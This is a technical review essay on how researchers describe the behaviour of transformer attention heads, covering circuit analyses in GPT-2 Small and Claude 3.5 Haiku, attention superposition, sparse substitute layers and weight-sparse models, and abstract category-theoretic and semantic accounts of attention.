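When Redwood's researchers described the experiment to some of Olsson's collaborators and asked them to guess the result, they predicted the simple account's low score roughly correctly. Even the refined account does not cover texts that end in other tokens. It also corrects the description of a single job, induction, which the heads still perform but with more information than the simple account includes.

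### Position or "and"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about John and Mary with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect which of the two names is repeated and pass on a signal that seemed to be about that name's position, though exactly what it encoded remained unclear.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of the model's attention layers. In one layer, they deleted the features one at a time and found three with a clear effect on the answer. All three are active on repeated names, and they differ in whether the name first appeared before or after "and". This difference was not visible in the attention patterns, which look like ordinary induction in both cases.

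To test the idea, they replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with those copied from other texts. These texts had different names, extra words at the beginning and more words between the two occurrences, but they kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained about 93% of its preference for the right name, on a scale where deleting the outputs gives 0%. It retained about 43% when the only difference in the other text was "alongside" instead of "and". Changing that one word had a larger effect than all the changes of position combined, although 43% is too high for "and" to be the only cue.

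Franco and colleagues' "second item in a parallel pair" signal at "Kelly", in "Jack and Kelly", fits this account because the second item comes after "and". They also traced a separate circuit for every prompt, using both name orders and 15 different wordings. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, they fell into smaller groups based on wording, such as whether a sentence began with "Then" or "While". An account of how GPT-2 Small solves the task may therefore not apply even to another model of similar size. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same heads for the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals that guided those heads depended on the language.

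A head can also have roles that never appear in the task researchers use to study it. Kissane and colleagues read the ten features most strongly associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. The estimate depends on a person judging which roles are unrelated, which can be difficult.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

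Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels describe what a head does on the prompt they studied, and they don't expect that to be all it does on other prompts. HeadVis, an interactive tool Anthropic released in May 2026, lets researchers check such labels against ordinary text. It shows the texts on which a head attends most strongly and breaks individual attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Luger and colleagues used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their success varied widely from head to head.

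The rhyme-matching head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues found it by searching for induction heads, and on some texts it performs ordinary induction. In the rhyme, the largest term in the attention score paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies as in literal induction, so they could describe it from start to finish. But they show the breakdown for only one pair of tokens and do not report how much of the head's attention on ordinary text fits the description.

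They also found induction heads that match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms and items in the same place in two lists. Heads that copy literally tended to be in early layers, while heads that match more loosely tended to be in the middle layers.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found that the line-width head, an early-layer attention head, helps the model track the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from "776" to "1" in "1776" and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", because the tokenizer splits both.

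To check whether these jobs were also distinct inside the head, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, the keys and the outputs each formed separate clusters for the three jobs. They treat this as a source of hypotheses, not proof, because the directions that vary most may not be the ones that affect attention. A more direct test would replace the head with three heads that each do one job and check whether together they reproduce the original.

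An attention head can do several unrelated jobs and write the result of each in a different direction, which lets later layers distinguish them. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

The description of the years was too broad, which none of the examples had revealed. The breakdowns of individual scores paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head links the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues kept a prompt fixed and tried different years, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. A breakdown for 1776 explains the score for that year, but researchers still have to guess which other years work the same way.

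The answer-selection head is a middle-layer head that Kamath and colleagues had studied on the question about the end of World War II. None of the ordinary texts on which it attended most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters to suggest separate functions.

The head always copies content from the token it attends to, but it is harder to say what makes it attend to a token. Luger and colleagues looked at a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies the sentiment of a text, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a key-side feature marked some content as relevant, and a query-side feature indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. But the features were completely different in each case, so the head might have one general job or many similar ones.

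Luger and colleagues then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other kinds of text. These features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so their similarity comes from the head's key matrix. When the researchers repeated the test with a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years. The results support the idea that the answer-selection head has a single job. The researchers lean towards that view, but they have examined only a handful of examples.

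The main difficulty with broad descriptions is that they make no precise claim to test. "The head attends to relevant content" fits every example so far, but nobody can use it to pick out the relevant token before seeing where the head attends. For example, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that a "correct answer" feature cannot work when the options come before the question. The broader description could fit that case too, if the query contained the answer and matched it with the option's content. It would then fit both orders but predict little about either.

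**The same-set head.** The fourth head, also in a middle layer, mostly attends between places, people and teams. At first it seemed to link things that belong together, but in one text it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In sentences that Luger and colleagues then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

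Luger and colleagues then tested the pattern on the 185 sentences about cities, and the foreign city received more attention than the others in 98% of cases. The head's queries and keys show how this happens. The researchers computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. They measured the cosine similarity between the resulting queries and keys, where −1 means opposite directions.

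| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

Countries and their cities start out slightly similar, and the head's matrices reverse the sign of that similarity. This lowers the scores of the country's own cities, so the foreign city gets more attention without the head needing to recognise it as foreign. This doesn't explain why the head attends to cities at all. Subtracting the averages removes anything that all the countries or all the cities have in common, which could include a general tendency to attend to places.

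The same relation explains why this head attended from "Ivory" to "a" in the text about a trip to Zambia. The Zambian features at "a" came from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier word connected with the country.

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with the Zambian capital, Lusaka, lowered it to 0.10. For the other 51 African countries tested, the median was 0.27. Most of these weights were higher than Zambia's, as the account predicts, but the median is far below 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast other than being a different country must have mattered. Also, in the written sentences the head attended to the item that did not fit, whereas here it attended from that item.

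Ordinary texts remain hard to interpret even for someone who knows what to look for. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places. In others it attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out, and in many it is hard to tell whether the pattern holds. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found part of what the head does with places. The 98% figure comes from sentences built to isolate that part, so it doesn't measure how often the head behaves this way elsewhere.

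### What separates the four heads

| Head | Layer | Is the relevant property visible in the word? | Is there a precise statement to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme-matching | Probably middle | Yes, as a sound | Yes |
| Line-width | Early | Yes | Yes, for each job |
| Answer-selection | Middle | No | No |
| Same-set | Middle | Sometimes | Yes, for part of its behaviour |

Depth matters partly because later layers receive vectors that earlier layers have already changed. In an early layer, the vector at "776" is mostly about "776", so the token is a good guide to what the head matches. By the middle layers, the vector at "a" can contain information about Zambia. Kissane and colleagues found a similar trend in GPT-2 Small: features in the first four layers were mainly about single tokens and short phrases, and those in the middle layers were more abstract.

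But depth cannot be the whole explanation. Looser induction heads also tend to be in the middle layers, yet the rhyme-matching head was the easiest of the four to describe. It helps that readers can hear whether two words rhyme, whereas they can't tell from the word "1945" that the model has marked it as the correct answer. Luger and colleagues chose these four heads as case studies, and four such heads are too few to separate the effect of depth from the effect of how visible a relation is in the words themselves.

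A precise description can be useful even if it is wrong, because experiments can test it. For example, a simple experiment showed that "the head links the parts of any year from 1000 to 1999" is wrong about 1987. The description of the answer-selection head cannot be tested this way until someone can state which content counts as relevant.

### Better tools or no short description

One interpretation of these results is that short descriptions exist, but researchers need better tools to find them. The revised account of the indirect-object task supports this, because an unexplained signal became easy to describe once SAEs were available. Copy suppression, a single rule from McDougall and colleagues, is another example because it accounts for heads that had seemed to favour wrong answers on narrow tasks. More people can now look for such cases, since Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus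 NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages for over 36,000 heads in 37 models.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, automated the search. They gave a language model a summary of each head's strongest attention weights on simple stories and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. If $\hat{A}$ is the predicted pattern, they scored a program by its overlap with the real one:

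$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

On new stories, the best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2 Small, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The overlap increased with model size across these three models. The best program for a head was usually one written for a different head, which suggests that many heads follow a few general patterns.

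These figures are less impressive for heads with attention sinks. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention in every row and spreads the rest over relevant words. A program that always predicts the first token has an overlap of 0.9/1.1, or 82%, without describing any relation between words. Programs of roughly this kind were the best fit for a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads. Attention sinks may also complicate comparisons between layers. The programs fitted GPT-2's later layers better than its early ones, while the HeadVis examples might suggest the opposite.

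Hayes and colleagues also replaced real attention patterns with the programs' predictions, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16%. Programs from the wrong category raised it far more. But in TinyLlama, switching off the same heads did no more harm than using the programs until about a quarter of the heads were affected. The model probably didn't need the first heads they replaced, so the experiment is a better test of the programs for heads replaced later.

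The other interpretation is that some heads have no short description. Luger and colleagues consider it possible that a single job can involve many independent matches, perhaps nearly as many as the head has dimensions. The answer-selection head may be an example. Some heads in GPT-2's higher layers may be too, since the rules from Friedman and colleagues fitted less well there, although Friedman and colleagues note that poor input features could be the cause.

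A description has to be long only if the matches have no common pattern. Literal induction needs a separate match for every word, but the rule "X matches the token after X" covers them all. Several jobs can also be described briefly if each follows a short rule.

Researchers could distinguish the two interpretations by measuring how accuracy on ordinary text increases with the length of the description. Friedman and colleagues have already plotted accuracy against the number of rules, but on a fairly easy set of texts. The new test should use a random sample of text that includes weak attention but leaves out attention to sinks. Researchers would fix the description in advance, delete everything it does not mention, as McDougall and colleagues did, and then measure how much of the head's effect remains.

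Researchers would then repeat the test with better features. If the tools were the problem, a description of the same length should explain more of the head's behaviour with each improvement, until a few rules cover nearly all of it. If the head has no short description, each gain in accuracy will still require many more rules, whichever features they use. To check that the method distinguishes these cases, they could first try it on small models trained either to follow a simple rule or to memorise an arbitrary table of word pairs.

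The description also needs to be tested both where the feature is active and where the described pattern occurs. Kissane and colleagues did this for a feature in a small model that predicts "board" by induction. They wrote a rule to detect the pattern and found that strong activations almost always matched it, though some weak ones did not. They also searched a million tokens and found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the feature was inactive. In many of these, the text contained a stronger case of induction for another word.

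Someone would first have to write a description for the answer-selection head that identifies the relevant token without using the head's attention. Luger and colleagues suggest that a language model could then compare this description with every example and report the ones that don't fit. Success would show that the head has a short description, but failure would be weaker evidence that it has none, because a better choice of features might reveal one.

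## Whether the attention head is the right unit to describe

An attention head may lack a short description because it is the wrong unit to describe. The line-width head does three unrelated jobs, and induction on the "Aunt Sally" prompt depends on many heads. The attention superposition hypothesis would explain both observations. It holds that a model spreads one attentional function over several heads, and that one head carries parts of several functions. If this is true, a description of a single head mixes parts of different relations.

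### Three functions in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic tested the idea on an artificial task with five functions, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit. A small model had to reproduce their combined output with two heads. Each head used a weighted mixture of the five attention patterns and combined the five OV circuits with the same weights.

A version with three functions, "name", "bracket" and "rhyme", is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, each function writes to its own entry of the output. The table lists each function's weight in the two mixtures.

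| Function | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 | 0 |
| Bracket | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The rows are three arrows of length 1, at equal angles in a plane. Write $m_f$ for the row of function $f$, $A^f$ for its attention pattern and $O_f$ for its OV matrix. The two heads together then produce

$$\mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{f,g} (m_f\cdot m_g) \sum_j A^f_{ij}\, O_g\, x_j$$

The product $m_f\cdot m_g$ is 1 if $f$ and $g$ are the same function and −0.5 if they differ. Suppose only "name" has a token to attend to, and each OV matrix turns that token into a 1. The three output entries are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The model's last step sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, the same result as if "name" had its own head.

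If "name" and "bracket" are active together, the entries are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both functions operate at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel completely. So the arrangement works only for functions that are rarely active together. Anthropic also found that superposition tended not to appear unless most entries in the OV circuits were zero. The example allows negative attention weights, which softmax does not, so a real transformer would have to cancel the unwanted outputs in some other way.

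### The dispute over the toy models

In the January experiment, the researchers defined the functions themselves and used training only to set the mixture. Earlier experiments had trained real one-layer transformers, but their results were harder to interpret.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) used skip-trigrams that begin with the same token. For example, after an earlier 0, the model should predict 4 if the current token is 1, and 5 if it is 2. A single head would confuse the two answers, just as it would confuse the endings of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the task had more of these patterns than the model had heads, training spread each pattern over at least two heads. Anthropic's researchers interpreted this as attention superposition.

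Two months later they withdrew much of that interpretation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains that two heads can handle a large number of these patterns without any error:

| Text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 0, current token 1 | attends to 1, predicts 4 | attends to 0, adds nothing | 4 |
| No 0, current token 1 | attends to 1, predicts 4 | attends to 1, cancels the prediction | no preference |

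This is an ordinary conditional rule divided into two steps. Trained models divided the work less neatly, and each head handled some of the patterns. Even so, the researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word.

The LessWrong post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposed a different task. Each text contains two numbers from 1 to 4, which may be the same, and the answer depends on the pair. The trained model had two heads. One attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and the other used the reverse order. Given 3 and 4, each head attended to a different number and raised the scores of several answers, but the right answer was the only one whose score both heads raised.

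As the post acknowledges, one head can also solve this task if it has at least four dimensions, enough to keep the four numbers separate. The head attends equally to both numbers in the input. Each number adds 3 points to the answer for that number twice and 2 points to the answer for every other pair that includes it. For 3 and 4, the right answer gets 4 points and no other gets more than 3. For 3 twice, the right answer gets 6 and no other gets more than 4. The trained heads had five dimensions each, so either one had enough for the whole task.

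Some tasks need more than one head. *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* proves that a one-layer model without MLPs and with a single head cannot solve a certain selection problem on any graph that contains a cycle, however wide the head is. But a function that needs two heads is still one function, whereas superposition in the strict sense requires more functions than heads. Researchers can't count the functions until they understand the algorithm. In May 2023, for example, they mistakenly counted skip-trigrams when the model was following a conditional rule.

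### Splitting attention into thousands of small heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites two direct signs of superposition in language models. "Successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also handle acronyms and copying, and several heads together produce some features of attention outputs. Both observations are compatible with superposition, but a head can have several functions without sharing any of them with other heads, and several heads can perform the same function simply because some are redundant.

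He and colleagues therefore built a substitute for the attention layer, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. It has far more heads than the original, but each one reads a single number from every token and writes along a single direction $w_h$:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}^h\, v_j^h, \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_h$$

Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z_i^h$ contribute at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 in each layer, and 64 are active at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 replace 32, and 128 are active. He and colleagues trained the substitute to predict the original layer's output from the same input, minimizing only the squared error. In one comparison of training methods, the substitute left about 11% of the variance in the output unexplained.

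Some of the small heads are easy to describe. One performs induction only for the word "you", and two of Pythia's original heads contribute to it almost equally. Six small heads in Llama bring the two numbers in "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. Three of them respond to the first number, one because it lies between 27 and 43, one because it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and one because it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Other small heads attend from every later token back to words about one topic, such as the presidency.

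He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of each small head's output. In Pythia-160M, one was enough for about half of the small heads. About a quarter needed two, and the remaining quarter needed three or more. (The main text of the paper says that about 25% are spread over several heads, which fits only the last group.)

Lorsa's design influences these results. Each Lorsa head can write in only one direction, so the method has to split general copying into separate heads for "you", for surnames and so on, even if the model uses one rule for all of them. The heads also don't attend independently, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share a QK circuit. Giving each head its own smaller circuit made the predictions much worse. Each group is therefore rather like an ordinary head whose output is split into single directions.

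The substitute's QK circuits also differ from the originals. When He and colleagues forced the substitute to use the original query and key matrices, the unexplained variance rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. The version trained without this constraint is more accurate, but it may attend to tokens based on criteria that no head in the original model uses.

### Giving each feature its own mixture of heads

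Anthropic had tried a similar wide attention layer and put it aside because it was hard to train. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (2025), describe what they built instead, a multitoken transcoder. It keeps the original attention patterns and learns which mixture of them moves each feature:

$$\mathrm{output}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j\le i} \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{fh}\, A_{ij}^h\Big)\, z_f^{(j)}$$

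Here $z_f^{(j)}$ is the strength of feature $f$ at the token that the model reads, $\lambda_{fh}$ is head $h$'s share in moving the feature, and $d_f$ is the direction written at the destination token. An extra pattern, in which every token attends only to itself, lets the transcoder represent computation that moves nothing between tokens. Training minimises the squared error in the layer's output, with penalties that keep most features inactive.

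Many of the resulting relations were readable with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to whatever is surprising, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that the text is about to reverse. Induction features used very similar mixtures of heads, mainly those already known for induction.

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which a single head had to move each feature. At the same error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. A more flexible model will usually fit better, so the feature counts alone are weak evidence, but flexibility does not explain why the relations became less coherent. Jermyn and colleagues call the result a "moderate update" towards superposition.

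A function may also span more than one layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained an SAE on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs needed for the same error. If functions do span layers, even a perfect account of one attention layer would describe some of them only in part.

Like TensorLens, a multitoken transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model and can't explain them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. They struggled to get the error below 25% without using too many features when each pair used a single direction on each side. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of that reconstruction.

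### Replacing the whole model

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaced only a model's MLPs, using transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from a few active features. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, has built "complete replacement models" that use transcoders in place of the MLPs and Lorsa in place of the attention layers, so that every step of the computation passes through small units. The release notes of OpenMOSS's software package *Llamascopium* date these models to February 2026.

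Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the method for Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa unit, it lists the features and pairs of features that contribute most to the attention score, as QK attribution does for ordinary heads. The graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas now includes attention units as well as MLP features. In 2025, He and colleagues had tried a complete replacement on a two-layer transformer. This produced a clear graph of induction, but the small model could do little else of interest.

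Errors can build up when every layer is replaced. Circuit tracing usually corrects for this by recording what the transcoders missed on a given text and adding it back. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the replacement model then behaves exactly like the original, but only on that text. As with QK attribution, this exact agreement is not evidence that the units are right.

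### Removing connections from a trained model

Other researchers change the model so that its own heads and weights become easier to describe. An early attempt, *Gated Attention Blocks*, tried to remove superposition from toy models by altering the attention layer. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, applied a related idea to full language models. They gave every pair of tokens in every head a gate $G_{ij}$ that is either open or closed:

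$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = G_{ij}\,A_{ij}, \qquad P(G_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

They then continued training to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss near a chosen target. The penalty on open gates automatically strengthened when the loss was below the target and weakened when it was above.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
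| GPT-2 Small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. On average, a head in the sparse GPT-2 has far less than one open connection per reading token. The attention sinks mostly disappeared, and from the sixth layer on, heads attended very little to the first token. A head writes nothing when its gates are closed, so it probably no longer needs a sink.

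Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter in a copying task, and 9 in the sparse version. The nine showed clear induction patterns. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse version carried most of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of these five heads responded to features for "opposite" and "large". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "opposite" features were on the query side, so the two models may not match queries to keys in the same way.

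The sparse model relies on partly different heads and connections from the original. Only 40 to 50% of the most important heads for a task were the same in both versions of GPT-2. The overlap in single connections was 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues expected this because they aimed to reorganise the computation, but it makes the nine copying heads a poor guide to what the other 61 were doing.

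### Training with almost no weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed connections between the parts of a model instead of between tokens. They trained small models from scratch on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

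The circuit for each of 20 simple tasks was the smallest part of the model found that could do the task while everything else stayed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not easily do the task without it.

The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has nine connections. An early MLP computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. At least for this task, this fully describes where the head attends and what it moves.

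Another circuit determines whether a list should end in one bracket or two. One head attends almost equally to all tokens and averages a signal for opening brackets. A later head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type, and another head later matches the name and retrieves the type, much like an induction head.

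*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and explains single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights have a meaning of their own, which is not true of ordinary models.

This clarity requires weight-sparse models to use 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to reach the most capable models. Even in weight-sparse models, some concepts are spread over several components. The components of the quotation-mark circuit also have 32 other connections, which the account of this task leaves out.

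### How to compare the units

A substitute such as Lorsa does not change the original model, but its readable units may exist only in the substitute. Researchers can instead describe the parts that a sparse model computes with, though few people use such models. In both cases, researchers have to show that the description also holds for the original model.

A low error in reproducing a layer's output is not enough to validate a substitute for that layer, because an 11% error could be harmless noise or could contain the one signal that a prediction depends on. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a substitute reproduces the layer's output from how well the model works with the substitute in place, and adds that changes to the substitute should have the same effects as changes to the original.

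A fair test would compare whole heads, Lorsa heads and multitoken features using descriptions of equal length, fixed in advance. Researchers would put each substitute into the model, without adding back its errors, and measure how much the predictions change. They would then test the units one at a time. If a Lorsa head writes $z_i^h w_h$ at some token, they could subtract that vector from the original model's residual stream and check whether the prediction changes as it does in the substitute. To test why the head attends to a token, they could remove the key-side feature it depends on and check whether the original layer writes less along $w_h$.

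The smaller units are the better choice, at least for the functions tested, if they predict these effects better than whole heads do, but they add nothing if whole heads do equally well. The method should also be tested on models with known functions. It should find three units in a network that packs three functions into two heads, and two units in a two-head network where each head has one function. If it finds dozens of units in both, the result would reflect the method's design rather than the networks' structure.

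Findings from sparse models can be tested by checking whether their predictions hold in ordinary models. The predicted mistake on long lists did occur in ordinary models, although they might make it for a different reason. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate internal states between a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They did not test whether the ordinary model's heads attend for the same reasons as the sparse model's, which a description of the relation would need to establish.

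## Whether highly abstract accounts explain anything

A description of an attention head, a Lorsa unit or a sparse circuit always refers to particular weights or features. Some researchers leave these out and describe only the structure that all attention heads share. Such descriptions apply to more models than an account of a single head does, but it isn't obvious that they help explain why a head attends to one token rather than another.

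### Attention in category theory

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. A category consists of objects, arrows from one object to another, and a rule for combining two arrows into one. *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (O'Neill, 2025) uses the category whose objects are vector spaces and whose arrows are linear maps. Linear maps preserve sums and multiples, so doubling the input doubles the output.

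Computing a query $W_Qx$ is linear in this sense if the matrix stays fixed. O'Neill treats the matrices as a further input, which gives one map from weights and tokens to queries, keys and values:

$$(W_Q, W_K, W_V),\ (x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \longmapsto\ \big(W_Qx_i,\ W_Kx_i,\ W_Vx_i\big)\ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n$$

The map is "parametric" because the weights are one of its inputs. A functor maps one category to another and preserves how arrows combine, and an endofunctor maps a category to itself. O'Neill argues that the parametric map induces an endofunctor $F$, and that a stack of attention layers corresponds to applying $F$ repeatedly. Joining stacks of every height gives the "free monad" on $F$, which is roughly the most general structure that repeating $F$ can produce.

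O'Neill aims to describe separate lines of research in one set of terms. The QK and OV circuits become parametric maps, and a path of information through several heads becomes a composition of these maps. Induction, for example, is a composition of two stages, one for each head. The account also covers symmetry, since shuffling the tokens before computing queries, keys and values gives the same result as shuffling afterwards. It covers position encodings as well. If the vector $p_m$ added at position $m$ satisfies $p_{m+n} = p_m + p_n$, the added vectors combine in the same way as the positions. The sine and cosine encoding of the original transformer doesn't satisfy this condition, so O'Neill requires only that it give each position a different vector.

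O'Neill covers only the linear components and leaves out softmax, layer normalisation and the nonlinear step in the MLPs. Without softmax, the theory contains no attention patterns. The scores also aren't linear in the tokens, although O'Neill describes them that way. For one-entry vectors 2 and 3 and weights of 1, the score is 6. Doubling both vectors raises it to 24, whereas a linear map would give 12. The main theorem covers only queries, keys and values, and a head computes each of these from a single token, so the theorem contains no relation between two tokens. The comparison with stacked layers is also loose, since $F$ returns queries, keys and values, whereas the next layer of a real transformer reads what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream.

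### Attention as a set of points of view

Marco Giunti and Fabrizia Giulia Garavaglia, in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, start instead with a formal semantics, a set of explicit rules that assign meanings to symbols. In their semantics, each token vector as a whole refers to an object, the token, and each of its entries stands for a property. The number in the entry is the token's value for that property. Parameters such as weight matrices don't refer to objects, and their entries stand for properties only in relation to the vector they act on.

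The properties follow two rules. In projection, written $P \odot Q$, the parameter's property $Q$ replaces the vector's property $P$, unless a special marker preserves $P$. In property sum, written $P \oplus Q$, two different properties combine into a new one, but a property combined with itself stays the same.

In an attention score, the query is the vector and the keys are its parameters. The property $P^K_\ell$ of each key entry replaces the property $P^Q_\ell$ of the matching query entry, and the property sum combines the results:

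$$A = \bigoplus_{\ell}\big(P^Q_\ell \odot P^K_\ell\big) = P^K_1 \oplus P^K_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus P^K_{d}$$

All the keys in a head have the same list of properties, so $A$ is the same property whichever token the key comes from, and only its value differs. If the scores from "Aunt" to "Sally", "sad" and itself are 2, 0 and 0, these are three values of the single property $A$ for "Aunt", one relative to each token. Softmax changes the numbers, but they remain values of $A$.

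The head then averages the value vectors. The property $P^V_h$ of each value entry replaces $A$, and every token contributes the same property:

$$\bigoplus_j\big(A \odot P^V_h\big) = P^V_h \oplus \cdots \oplus P^V_h = P^V_h$$

The output still refers to "Aunt", but its entries now represent the properties of the value vectors. The head writes the properties determined by the value vectors, in amounts affected by the attention weights.

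The derivation doesn't depend on softmax or on ordinary multiplication and addition. Giunti and Garavaglia conclude that it holds for any head with the same organisation, regardless of which operations carry out the steps or which architecture the head belongs to.

They also argue that similar mathematics can hide a difference in meaning. When a layer adds its output to the residual vector, the order of addition doesn't change the sum. But they treat the layer's output as the parameter, so its properties replace those of the residual vector. Oddly, this rule implies that even if a layer writes only zeros, leaving the residual vector's numbers unchanged, the vector's entries may now stand for different properties.

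Giunti and Garavaglia say they don't explain what grounds these meanings, that is, what makes an entry stand for one property rather than another. They think their own question comes first, because developing a theory of grounding requires knowing which parts of the system have meanings and how those meanings fit together.

### Telling one head from another

A previous-token head and an induction head do different jobs, so a useful account of token relations should distinguish them. It should also predict that removing the previous-token head's output will stop the induction head from attending to "Sally".

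The categorical account distinguishes one head from two heads in sequence, which captures something about induction. But any two heads in successive layers have the same form, including pairs that have nothing to do with induction. The account implies that a change to the first stage can affect the second, but not vice versa. It doesn't predict which token will lose attention. That depends on the weights, and anyone who has them can calculate it using the ordinary equations.

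The formal semantics assigns each head a property $A$ but provides no method for identifying it. The derivation would apply just as well to a head with random weights. Altering the key at "Sally" would change the value of $A$ from that point of view, but the semantics doesn't predict by how much, or whether the model would still answer "Sally".

One defence of both works is that they aim at generality, which can itself explain things. A fact about all heads needs an explanation that doesn't depend on the details of any one head. O'Neill's symmetry result explains why queries, keys and values contain no information about word order unless the token vectors already do. It also predicts the result of one intervention, shuffling the tokens, for every possible set of weights. Nobody could establish this by inspecting heads one at a time. Similarly, Giunti and Garavaglia can explain why replacing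 softmax would not by itself change which kinds of property a head writes.

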